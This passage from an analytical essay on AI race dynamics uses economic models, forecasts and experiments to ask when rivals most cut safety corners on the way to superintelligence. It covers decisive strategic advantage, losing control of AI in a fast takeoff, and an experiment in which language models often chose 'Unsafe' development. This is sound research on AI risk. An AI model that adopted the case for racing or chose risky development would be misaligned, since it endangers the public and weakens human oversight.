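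The pressure to race also depends on how the rivals feel about each other. Stafford and colleagues think the United Kingdom would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up with a new American weapon, whereas Russia might. Counting the companies or countries near the front can therefore exaggerate the pressure if some of them would not mind losing to each other.

The argument for an early peak also depends on rivals being closer together at the first transformative AI than they are later. If the same companies are still level when superintelligence comes within reach, their closeness is no reason to expect the race to peak at one stage rather than the other.

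Uncertainty about how long a lead will last is a stronger reason to hurry. Rendall and colleagues think that fear of a rival turning its lead into a decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. Suppose, for illustration, that a lead is worth 10 if it soon fades and 1,000 if it lasts. Even without planning for the worst, a competitor that sees only a 5 percent chance of the lead lasting should value it at about 60, the average of the two outcomes weighted by their probabilities. That is six times what a fading lead is worth.

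A competitor that did plan for the worst would have to assume the worst about safety too. L would then rise along with V, and the competitor might accept no more risk than before. Worst-case thinking adds to the pressure to race only if people fear losing more than a disaster.

Competition may well lead companies to neglect rare catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that fierce competition should make companies invest in preventing many kinds of accident, because doing so also improves the product. But a company gains no clear advantage from preventing a rare catastrophe that its customers have never seen, while losing its lead would reduce its revenue by the next quarter.

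### What happens after the first arrival

The reasons to race to the first transformative AI point to an early peak only if the pressure eases afterwards, and that claim is the weakest part of the argument.

A finding in Geist and Lohn's paper seems to support a peak at the first transformative AI. Experts at RAND's workshops agreed that the riskiest periods come immediately after AI makes something new possible, such as tracking an enemy's missile launchers. Errors and misunderstandings are relatively likely during this "break-in period" and should become rarer as people gain experience and the technology improves. But fewer mistakes don't necessarily mean a less intense race, since a country can make fewer mistakes with one system while becoming more eager to build the next one before its rivals do. Stafford and colleagues connect racing to mistakes, pointing out that intense competition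 can lead states to deploy a technology before the break-in period is over. Each new capability would also begin its own break-in period, so fast progress could produce one after another.

Followers might give up once someone else has won. Stafford and colleagues compare them to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind accept defeat, while those a little closer know that they can still win, but only by cutting corners. In the model, a follower cuts corners if it is capable enough and sufficiently hostile to the leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that participants who fell behind became less safe. It also cites earlier contest experiments in which people often took greater risks when they had little chance of winning. Giving up is therefore not the only response to being behind, and followers have less reason to give up if a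 second, larger prize is still available.

The followers might instead catch up, as they did with electricity and cars. Whether this eases the pressure depends on how fast they do it. In Gan's model, if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead. The companies would then move at the pace they would choose under a common rule, taking 69 months instead of 18 to reach top-expert-dominating AI. Real companies publish late and keep some of their research private. If a follower needs a year to catch up, the leader can still expect a year's reward for hurrying. Once the follower has caught up, the two start the next stage level, which is what was supposed to make the first stage so tense.

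The best argument for a later calm is that if a lead faded quickly, competitors might decide that they had exaggerated the value of being first and become more careful. But they could also decide that the first stage was a poor guide to the next. Alexander's own argument implies this, since he thinks technology would not spread in the usual way in a very fast takeoff.

Rules and agreements might also reduce the pressure, since transformative AI would make the subject hard for voters and governments to ignore. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, the policy writer Anton Leicht expects this to happen. He thinks proposals that match the scale of superintelligence will become politically viable only after companies have widely deployed human-level AI. But he calls the period between that point and superintelligence the most dangerous time, because governments will then be open to drastic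 measures of every kind, including disastrous ones.

Leicht gives several reasons to expect bad decisions. AI agents could take over much white-collar work across many countries at once, and the resulting anger could lead to crude bans or unaffordable social programmes. Countries without access to the best AI might attack before their rivals became too strong. Legislators would struggle to keep up and might not recognise the most important warnings amid so much alarming news. His forecast assumes that this period lasts for years, and if it lasted only months, governments might not manage to make any rules at all.

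The first large agreement of the AI-accelerated period limits safety risks but not speed. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the chip designer Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It includes voluntary standards, independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining unauthorized access, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

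Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and leaves companies with as much to gain from speed as before. Audits could still make AI safer by getting companies to put more effort into safety. But in the model, forcing every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the assumed level, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 percent. A common limit on the pace of research lowers it to 4 percent. The exact numbers are uncertain, but they illustrate how a rule could reduce the danger without making companies less eager to win.

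The accord came before AI had transformed the wider economy, so stronger rules could still follow. But supporters of the first-peak view can count an agreement as evidence that the pressure is easing only if it reduces the reward for arriving early.

### When the second prize would look smaller

The pressure peaks early only if competitors are less tempted to race for superintelligence than they were for the first transformative AI. This can happen even if superintelligence is worth far more, because winning the first race may help a competitor win the second.

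Suppose that the first prize is worth A in itself and that superintelligence is worth B. Let q be the amount by which winning the first race raises a competitor's chance of winning the second. The full value of winning the first race is then A + q × B. If the potential loss L is the same at both stages, a competitor accepts more risk at the first stage when

Δp₁ × (A + q × B) > Δp₂ × B

where Δp₁ and Δp₂ are the gains in the chance of winning from a month of speed at each stage. Dividing both sides by Δp₁ × B gives

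A / B > Δp₂ / Δp₁ − q

The table shows how large the first prize has to be, as a percentage of the second, for the pressure to peak early.

| q | A month counts equally at both stages | A month counts twice as much at the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 190% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 150% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 110% |

If winning the first race almost guarantees winning the second, competitors race hardest at the first stage even for a fairly small first prize, because they are really racing for superintelligence. If winning the first race helps little in the second, they race hardest at the first stage only if the first prize is nearly as valuable as superintelligence. If a month counts twice as much at the second stage, the first prize has to be worth more than superintelligence even when q is 0.9, which is hard to believe.

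The evidence on q is mixed. OpenAI's early lead in chatbots did not prevent Anthropic from overtaking it, which suggests a low value, but Sytsma's results suggest a high value once AI improves itself. He tested a strategy in which the follower waits until the leader is five times richer and then tries hard to hold it back, for example by restricting its access to chips. This prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-improving AI but in only 12 percent of the cases with it. A follower who understood this would want to act before the gap opened. But the lead that matters in those cases is the one held when AI begins to improve itself, and the competitor holding it may not have been the first to transform the economy.

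Competitors could also come to value the second prize less. Leicht expects progress toward superintelligence to be slow because companies will need new breakthroughs and more computing power. A prize that seems decades away is worth less today. Alexander thinks that a superintelligence under human control would create so much wealth that it would hardly matter who ruled, as long as the ruler was not a sadist. Someone who agreed with him would see little difference between winning and losing, so B would be small. Putin's remark suggests that he would disagree.

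A larger potential loss at the second stage would have a similar effect. Alexander believes that the winner of a very fast takeoff would lose control of its AI. A competitor that agreed would expect to gain almost nothing from winning.

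## The case for rising pressure on the way to superintelligence

The rising-pressure view depends on two claims. The first is that AI research done by AI speeds up progress, which makes a lead of a few months worth more. The second is that competitors therefore come to believe a few months will decide who wins, and so race harder even if they are wrong.

The argument can fail at any of these steps. AI may speed up research less than expected, or followers may speed up too and catch the leader. Competitors' fear of disaster may also grow as fast as their eagerness to win, which would leave r = Δp × V / L unchanged.

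### How far AI can speed up AI research

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI matched expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, a single leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to research effort are above 1, meaning that doubling the effort more than doubles the result. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI. If returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The estimates rest on limited data, and a shortage of computing power could well slow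 progress.

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and AI cannot produce more of it just by thinking faster. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily research labour can replace computing power. In their main model, labour replaces it easily, so adding many AI researchers could speed up progress on existing chips. In their alternative model, researchers have to run larger experiments as the leading AI systems grow, so extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. Better data from inside AI companies would be the obvious way to choose between the two models.

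In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) expect this bottleneck to slow progress but not necessarily stop the acceleration. Better algorithms have already made experiments and training runs more efficient, and AI researchers could continue that work. Chan and colleagues add that developers can already predict some results for large systems from very small experiments, though nobody knows how far this will go.

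Training also takes time. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines what he calls the generation time, the time one AI needs to produce its successor. Growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if this time shrinks towards zero. If it stays constant, progress can still be extremely fast, but it comes in larger and larger jumps. Suppose each generation takes three months and a follower is two months behind. The leader has the better generation for two months out of every three, and the follower matches it for the third. As the jumps grow, those two months become more valuable.

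If computing power is the main limit, a developer gains less by hurrying. The advantage goes to whoever has the most chips, and Sytsma notes that data centres take about one to five years to build. Skipping a month of safety tests would then matter less than having ordered enough hardware years earlier.

The acceleration might extend well beyond AI. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI's total capacity for mental work is growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's. Its scenario of a century's progress in ten years depends on this growth continuing once AI's capacity is similar to humanity's. A short lead in AI could then become a long lead in weapons or industry.

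The essay *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* disputes this, arguing that neither people nor machines get good at most things without practising on real problems, which is slow and expensive. AI that was brilliant at AI research could therefore remain mediocre at much else. Chan and colleagues similarly contrast AI software, where an AI agent can test a change almost at once, with biology, which may depend on slower and costlier experiments. A leader might pull far ahead in hacking or mathematics long before it could equip a better army.

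### Six months behind, or six months of progress behind

Writers disagree about whether leads grow or shrink as progress accelerates, partly because some measure a lead in time and others in capability. If two developers follow the same path six months apart at the ordinary pace, the leader is ahead by six months of ordinary progress. If both move twenty times faster and stay six months apart, the leader is ahead by ten years of ordinary progress. The follower still needs six months to reach the leader's current position, but the capability gap is twenty times wider.

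If the capability gap stays fixed at six months of ordinary progress, perhaps because the leader shares all its new discoveries, a follower working at twenty times the ordinary pace closes that gap in about nine days.

| Pace of progress | Capability gap if the follower stays six months behind | Calendar lead if the gap stays at six months of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 months of ordinary progress | 6 months |
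| 2 times faster | 1 year | 3 months |
| 5 times faster | 2.5 years | 5 weeks |
| 20 times faster | 10 years | 9 days |

Ord, Aschenbrenner, and Chan and colleagues all have the widening gap in mind. Ord warns that self-improving AI would increase a leader's advantage over a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all contest more likely, and the others write about small leads becoming decisive. Daniel Kokotajlo, in his later work, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect discoveries to spread or rivals to steal them, which is closer to the fixed gap.

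A month of delay means giving up twenty months of ordinary progress in either case, but a leader with a six-month calendar lead can spend that month on safety tests and still be five months ahead. If it keeps pulling away, it has less reason to skimp on safety. A leader with a nine-day lead would end the same month three weeks behind. But a nine-day lead is also worth less, since the rival will soon have the same abilities.

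The widening gap therefore mainly raises V, the value of winning, while the shrinking calendar lead mainly raises Δp. The pressure is greatest when the lead is short enough in calendar time to lose but the capability gap is still large enough to matter. For example, a two-month lead at twenty times the ordinary pace equals more than three years of ordinary progress, and the leader could lose half of it in one month of testing.

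### How large a lead would be enough

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a single project could dominate the world even if AI developed gradually. He assumed a "soft takeoff", a transformation like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with progress spread among many projects. His argument challenges a common view that no project could dominate under gradual development, because many others would be only slightly behind.

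Kokotajlo thinks that several times in the past 300 years the most powerful country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress is 10 times faster, a three-year lead is equivalent to a 30-year one, and if it is 100 times faster, a lead of about four months is enough. He thought an AI project could plausibly get that far ahead, and he put the chance that one would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more. The history is the weakest part of the argument, because Kokotajlo says he is no historian and because being able to defeat an outdated fleet doesn't mean a country could conquer the world.

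In Kokotajlo's main scenario, the leading project starts a year ahead, but leaks, sales and spying halve its lead. He compares the remaining six months with 15 to 150 years of the industrial revolution, but his own multipliers give only 5 to 50 years. Six months would match the 30-year lead only if progress were at least 60 times faster, so the scenario works only in the upper part of his range of multipliers.

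Kokotajlo also had to explain why no country managed this during the industrial revolution. Britain tried to keep its technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He argues that a company can keep secrets better than an economy, and only has to keep them for a few years. Leaks would not become 10 to 100 times more frequent just because research sped up, since the same kinds of people and institutions would guard the secrets. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to make its first atomic bomb.

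A few months later, Kokotajlo found what he called a big mistake in his argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Getting most of their ideas from published research instead is like having a strong wind push both cars equally. The distance between the cars then grows only slightly, while the leader's lead in time shrinks dramatically.

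Suppose a leader is three years ahead when its progress speeds up to ten times the ordinary pace. Nine-tenths of that progress comes from public research, which its follower can also use, and the follower makes no secret discoveries of its own. After a year, the capability gap has grown from three to four years of ordinary progress. But the follower, now moving at nine times the ordinary pace, could cover that distance in just over five months.

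Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such an acceleration would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. The lead needed for dominance shrinks as progress accelerates, but so do the leads that competitors have. He still thought that a single company doing 30 percent of the most important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage.

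The outcome therefore depends largely on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own secret work. That share could rise as AI takes over research, because companies use their best systems internally before anyone else can. It could fall if they publish their models, or if rivals learn to copy them quickly.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast and the leads of 2026

In *Situational Awareness*, written in 2024, Aschenbrenner claims that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if the intelligence explosion is fast. In that case, AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months. The leader might not even need to build new weapons, because its first superintelligences could perhaps shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking them. He claims only that this is plausible if the explosion is fast, and he gives no probability for it.

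He expected American companies to be well ahead of Chinese ones by default, because they had made the key breakthroughs. Within a few years, their better algorithms might help them as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he thought China could catch up by stealing those algorithms and building more data centres. In the previous decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total.

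By mid-2026, the frontier was more crowded than Aschenbrenner had expected. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of his major predictions. It rates three as on track, two as still open and two as too early to grade. The one clear failure was his prediction that open models, which anyone can download and run, would fade. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models were only four months behind the best closed ones. A commenter on *How did Leo do*, another evaluation of the essay, puts the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen about three to six months behind the frontier.

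American companies are even closer to one another. The AI Futures Project had imagined that in late 2025 the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, it put the actual lead among the top American companies at zero to two months.

These figures support Aschenbrenner's fear of a close race more than his account of how it would happen. He worried mainly about espionage, but followers can use open models to start near the frontier without spying. His most important claim, that a few months could decide everything, is still untested. Comparisons of public models may also understate companies' real leads, since a company's unreleased systems could be well ahead of anything its rivals have seen.

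### Copying, theft and sabotage

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone would get far enough ahead to dominate the others. They imagine numbered levels of AI capability, where a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They argue that a wide gap may be hard to open because each advance may take more computing power and data than the last, while a follower can train its own system on the outputs of the leader's. They add that military strength may depend on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which even very capable AI could not manufacture overnight.

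Rivals can also steal the leading system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels. Only the highest protects a company from a top-priority operation by a powerful state, and AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. A country that expected to fall permanently behind might sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres.

An intelligence explosion could quickly open a wide gap between the leader and its competitors. If a level ordinarily takes six months, a leader with a six-month calendar lead would be 20 levels ahead once both sides moved at 20 times the ordinary pace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress also makes humans more likely to lose control of the leading AI, which would leave no country with an advantage to use. But this reduces the pressure to race only if competitors believe it, and a government that trusts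 its own engineers to keep control will still expect to gain from winning.

The risk of theft makes lasting dominance less likely, but it can also make the race more dangerous. Aschenbrenner agrees that AI companies are easy to steal from. He infers that a country with a stolen copy of an automated researcher could start its own intelligence explosion and then overtake the original developer by being less careful. Theft would reduce the expected gain from leading, but it would also take away time the leader had hoped to spend on safety. It is unclear whether AI will help thieves more than defenders, and Kokotajlo thought it could go either way.

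Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also use a simple game to argue that racing is not in a country's interest. Two countries each get 3 points if neither races and 1 point if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0, so racing alone is no better for a country than mutual restraint. Supporters of racing would give the lone racer 4, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give it 3 because they doubt it would gain a decisive advantage.

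Restraint is still risky under these payoffs. If its rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether or not it races, but if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Any doubt about the rival therefore favours racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also rely on the claims that cooperation brings other benefits and that one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race. Restraint could have less influence on the rival as AI accelerates, because a country would lose more progress with each month it waited for a response.

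### The frontier or the wider economy

Having the best AI may matter less to a country than using AI widely. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that appeared to match leading American ones at a fraction of the cost, despite American export controls. Sytsma points out that such a success can close the gap in capability while leaving the gaps in data centres and in the use of AI across the economy. In his RAND study, he defines a "decisive economic advantage" as a lead that keeps growing until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

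In Sytsma's model, a leader can gain this advantage without self-improving AI, either by learning from wide use or by spending its extra income on hardware. A competitor counting on either route would care more about years of investment in factories, power stations and data centres than about finishing one model a month early.

In the model, however, these routes seldom made the leader 100 times richer. When they did, it typically took about fourteen and a half years, compared with about ten when AI sped up its own development. A few leaders with self-improving AI took only three years. Strong countermeasures against such leaders worked in about a quarter of cases if the follower acted early, but mostly failed once the leader was five times richer.

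The finding about self-improvement depends heavily on an assumption about how discoveries spread. At the top of Sytsma's range, a leader whose technology was 10 percent better than its rival's would have technology 21 percent better after about 17 months, and more than twice as good after a little over four years, if nothing else affected the gap. He got that top value by assuming that a quarter of the leader's faster software progress would survive as a lasting gap after knowledge had spread. If none of it survived, self-improvement would not widen the gap at all. Sytsma therefore assumed an answer to the question on which Kokotajlo changed his mind.

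An extra month of head start seems to matter most when the head start is short. In runs where investment responded quickly, extending the head start from three to six months raised the share of 100-fold outcomes from 46 to 53 percent, or a little over two percentage points per month. Between 6 and 24 months, each extra month added only about half a point. Each share comes from only 500 runs, so chance may explain some of the difference.

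These results modestly support the idea that a lead of months matters, since three-month leaders often became dominant. They don't show that such a lead decides the outcome, because even two-year leaders often failed to become dominant. The model measures income rather than military power, so its results don't rule out Aschenbrenner's scenario of a sudden victory by hacking.

### Racing for an imaginary advantage

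A change in belief alone can make a competitor accept more risk. For example, a month of speed might add 1 percentage point to its chance of winning if leads soon fade, and 20 points if months are decisive. A competitor that thinks months are 10 percent likely to be decisive expects to gain 2.9 points by hurrying. If it later raises that estimate to 50 percent, it expects to gain 10.5 points and, with V and L unchanged, will accept 3.6 times as much risk.

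Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, considers what happens if the United States races for a decisive advantage it cannot achieve. A much stronger country often still can't impose its will on an opponent, as the United States learned in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. A race with China could therefore end in a standoff like the Cold War, with more powerful weapons on both sides. Both countries would have taken the risks of racing, and neither would have gained a decisive advantage.

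The belief can also create the race it describes. Mateusz found little sign in early 2025 that the Chinese government was seeking world domination through AI, but thought an American project with that aim might provoke a Chinese one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise argued in 2025 that no real race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between companies and countries, and many leading models were open. A government that treated the race as inevitable could change all of this and so give its rival good reason to believe in the race too.

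People at competing companies already take the possibility of a decisive lead seriously. Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that this prospect could tempt its rivals into preemptive action. They want governments to consider limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and to prepare ways of checking that competitors keep to future agreements. Believing that a lead of a few months matters can thus make people more eager for a common limit as well as more eager to win.

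## How the gap between rivals changes their effort

A lead of a few months affects the race only through how competitors respond. The competitor behind may give up, spend more or cut corners, and the one ahead may relax or try to pull further away. The model of Armstrong and colleagues leaves out these responses because each team makes a single decision. In the 1980s, economists studying patent races built models in which companies can change their effort after each step. The race is fiercest early in some of these models and near the end in others.

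### Leaders, followers and ties

The first company to make a patentable discovery gets most of the profit from it. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, examines when companies keep competing for a patent and when all but one drop out. In its simplest model, two companies gain experience by doing research, and the one with more experience is always more likely to make the discovery. The patent is worth enough to cover one company's research costs, but not both companies'.

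Any head start, even a single day, then ends the race immediately. If both companies carried on, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience to make staying in worthwhile whatever the other did, and the follower would then have to quit. The follower expects this, so it quits at the start to save its money, even though it might have won by luck.

A follower stays in only if it has some hope of taking the lead. If the research has two stages, that hope could come from a lucky breakthrough that lets the follower complete the first stage before the leader does. Secrecy can also help. In another version of the model, companies advance one or two steps at a time, and neither sees the other's latest move until it is too late to respond. Two companies level near the end both sprint. A company one step behind either sprints or quits, and one two steps behind always quits. The leader then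 slows to a cheaper pace. A race between equals therefore begins with a burst of research and ends with one company working alone, much as the first-peak view would predict.

The race in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) looks more like the rising-pressure view. Two companies must each complete two equally difficult steps, and the first to finish both wins the prize. Success is partly luck, but spending more makes it come sooner. The leader always works harder than the follower. If the follower catches up, both work harder than at any earlier point in the race.

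The model does not determine how effort changes when one company first takes the lead. The leader has more reason to hurry because it is closer to the prize, but less reason if its rival is discouraged. In most of the cases Grossman and Shapiro calculated, the leader sped up and the follower slowed down or quit. The follower never worked harder after falling behind in these calculations, although they could construct a special example in which it did.

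Luck is important to these results. Grossman and Shapiro mention an earlier model by Christopher Harris and John Vickers in which research has no random element, and every company but one drops out at the start.

AI companies that fall behind have so far tended to keep competing, as Anthropic did before it overtook OpenAI. In theory, a tiny head start ends the race only if the prize is too small to support two competitors, which is not true of the current AI market. It might become true if the cost of building the best AI grew faster than the revenue from it.

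### A race in two steps

A small example based on Grossman and Shapiro's equations shows when each pattern appears. Step one stands for the first transformative AI and step two for superintelligence. Two companies compete for a prize of 1, which goes to the first to complete both steps. A company with effort x completes a step at a rate of x per year, so a step takes two years on average at an effort of 0.5. The company pays running costs of x²/2 per year, and the discount rate is 0.1, so money loses about a tenth of its value for each year of waiting. The example leaves out the risk of disaster.

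The way to solve such a race is to start at the end and work backwards. Suppose both companies have completed step one, and call the value of being in this position T. A little more effort costs x at the margin, and success raises the company's value from T to 1, so the best effort is x = 1 − T. The position also has to earn a return of 10 percent a year, which consists of the expected gain from winning, minus the expected loss from the rival's winning, minus running costs:

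0.1 × T = x × (1 − T) − x × T − x²/2

Replacing T with 1 − x gives 1.5x² − 0.9x − 0.1 = 0. The solution is an effort of about 0.70 for each company, and the position is worth about 0.30.

Now suppose only one company has completed step one. Let M be the value of leading and N the value of following, with efforts x and y. The leader is working towards the prize, so x = 1 − M. The follower is working towards a tie, so y = 0.30 − N. The same reasoning gives two equations:

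0.1 × M = x × (1 − M) − y × (M − 0.30) − x²/2

0.1 × N = y × (0.30 − N) − x × N − y²/2

The leader's effort comes to about 0.47 and the follower's to about 0.25. Leading is worth 0.53 and following only 0.05.

At the start, a success is worth the difference between leading and not having begun. Let S be the value of the starting position and z each company's effort, so z = 0.53 − S. Then

0.1 × S = z × (0.53 − S) − z × (S − 0.05) − z²/2

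which gives an effort of about 0.35 each and a starting position worth 0.18. Two companies that are level one step from the end therefore work twice as hard as they did at the beginning.

The follower catches up to tie the leader in only about 35 percent of races, and in the rest the leader finishes first. Being first to complete step one raises a company's chance of winning the whole race to about 83 percent and cuts its rival's to about 17 percent.

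The first transformative AI would also be valuable in itself. If the first company to complete step one immediately gets a separate prize, both companies work harder at the start, but their effort afterwards doesn't change because the prize has already been paid. Effort at the start is higher than at any later point a race can reach only if this prize exceeds about 0.52, or just over half the value of superintelligence. If the follower never catches up, a prize of about 0.18 is enough, because effort at the start only has to exceed the leader's effort of 0.47.

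Changing what the follower can do after step one has an even larger effect. The table shows the companies' efforts when step one has no separate prize.

| After one company completes step one | Each company at the start | Leader while ahead | Follower while behind | Each company when tied near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The follower has to complete it too | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| The follower gets the result immediately | 0.11 | – | – | 0.70 |
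| The follower is shut out | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0 | – |

If the result of step one leaks immediately, neither company tries hard at first, since each can wait for the other to succeed. After the leak, they compete for superintelligence as equals. If completing step one shuts the rival out, both companies work hardest at the start, and the winner reduces its effort once it is alone. Grossman and Shapiro discuss similar arrangements, in which the leader licenses its early results to its rival or patents them.

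The first-peak view is therefore more plausible if the first transformative AI eliminates the competition or is very valuable in itself. The rising-pressure view is more plausible if followers can copy, steal or rediscover what the leader has done, because rivals are then more likely to be level when they approach superintelligence.

### An experiment with people

The companies in these models calculate perfectly, but people do not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them to play companies in a race. The game was completed by 340 people. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance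 of being the last.

Unsafe development also paid better in every round:

| Your choice | If your rival chooses Safe | If your rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

These sums were tiny compared with the prize of 100 (worth £2), which went to whoever was ahead at the end or was shared if players tied. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Its probability depended on how often that player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent in different versions of the game.

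Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, although the researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent. In a version the researchers added later, with a maximum of 10 percent, the figure was 64 percent, a small to moderate difference. How much risk people accepted in a separate gambling task did not predict how they played.

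The rival's behaviour mattered more. When a player had just chosen Safe and the two were about level, the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 percent.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a lead of one full step reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, enough to lower a 50 percent chance to 43 percent. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis ignored players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler analysis, which assumed that position had the same effect in every situation, found no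 clear effect. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, came closest to the human average of 56 percent. People differed greatly from one another, while most models kept to a narrow range of strategies.

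The models responded differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe about 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. When the researchers told it that its company's chief was fond of risk, it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues point out that this reversal may be an illusion, because a player that often chooses Unsafe moves faster, so it is more likely to be in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time regardless of its position.

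Such instructions had a much larger effect than position in the race. Replacing the most cautious description of the company's chief with the most daring raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies let AI agents decide how fast to move, the wording of the agents' instructions could matter more than the state of the race.

It is also unclear how well such models follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and an expected payoff only 17 percent. They did not report the same test for the models that produced the results above, so those models' choices may reflect the wording of the task more than any strategy.

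### Laggards who quit and laggards who gamble

In the laboratory game, the experimenters isolated one cause by changing only the risk and keeping the competition the same, which nobody can do with OpenAI or the Chinese government. The finding that people copy a rival's unsafe choices is therefore useful evidence about a mechanism that AI companies often cite to explain why they cannot slow down alone.

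The experiment is weak evidence of how strong that mechanism is in a company or a state. The players made their decisions alone in about twenty minutes, and the most they could lose was a few pounds. An AI company has a board, customers, regulators, and engineers who may object or resign, while a government has rival ministries and an electorate. Some of these groups would restrain a reckless leader, but investors or generals might push a cautious one to hurry.

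Laggards in the experiment seem to have taken more risk, while those in the patent models tend to give up. These findings are compatible because the laggards faced different incentives. In a patent race, catching up costs money that a laggard will probably never recover. In the experiment, an Unsafe choice brought in extra money and a player who stayed behind could not suffer a setback, so losing players had very little reason to avoid risk.

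In the two-step example, the follower may show both kinds of behaviour at once, cutting its research budget and its safety tests. It spends less than the leader because it has less to gain from a success, 0.25 compared with 0.47. It also has less to lose, because its position is worth 0.05 and the leader's is worth 0.53. If each company lost everything it could still expect from the race in a disaster, the follower would accept about five times as much risk as the leader for the same increase in speed.

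The same calculation weakens the case for a late peak. Companies that are tied near the end put in twice the effort they did at the start. But because they also have more to lose, they would accept only about 17 percent more risk for the same increase in speed, so rising effort is a poor guide to how intense the race is.

Real laggards also differ from one another. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, the worrying laggard is a capable one that hates to lose. An AI company in second or third place could also cause a disaster without winning the race, which was not possible in the experiment.

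Emery-Xu and colleagues examine what happens when the loser's precautions also affect the risk of disaster. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because it bears the full burden of its own precautions but controls only part of the danger. In the version where neither state knows its capability, suppose the two sides' precautions count equally and a rival's victory is 90 percent as bad as a disaster. Each state then chooses a safety level about 45 percent lower than if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless both would otherwise have been extremely careful.

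### Knowing where the rival stands

Companies in the two-step example always know who is ahead. Real competitors see each other's released products but not each other's internal systems. Whether more openness would lead them to race less hard depends on what they would find out and on how much a small lead matters (the race's decisiveness).

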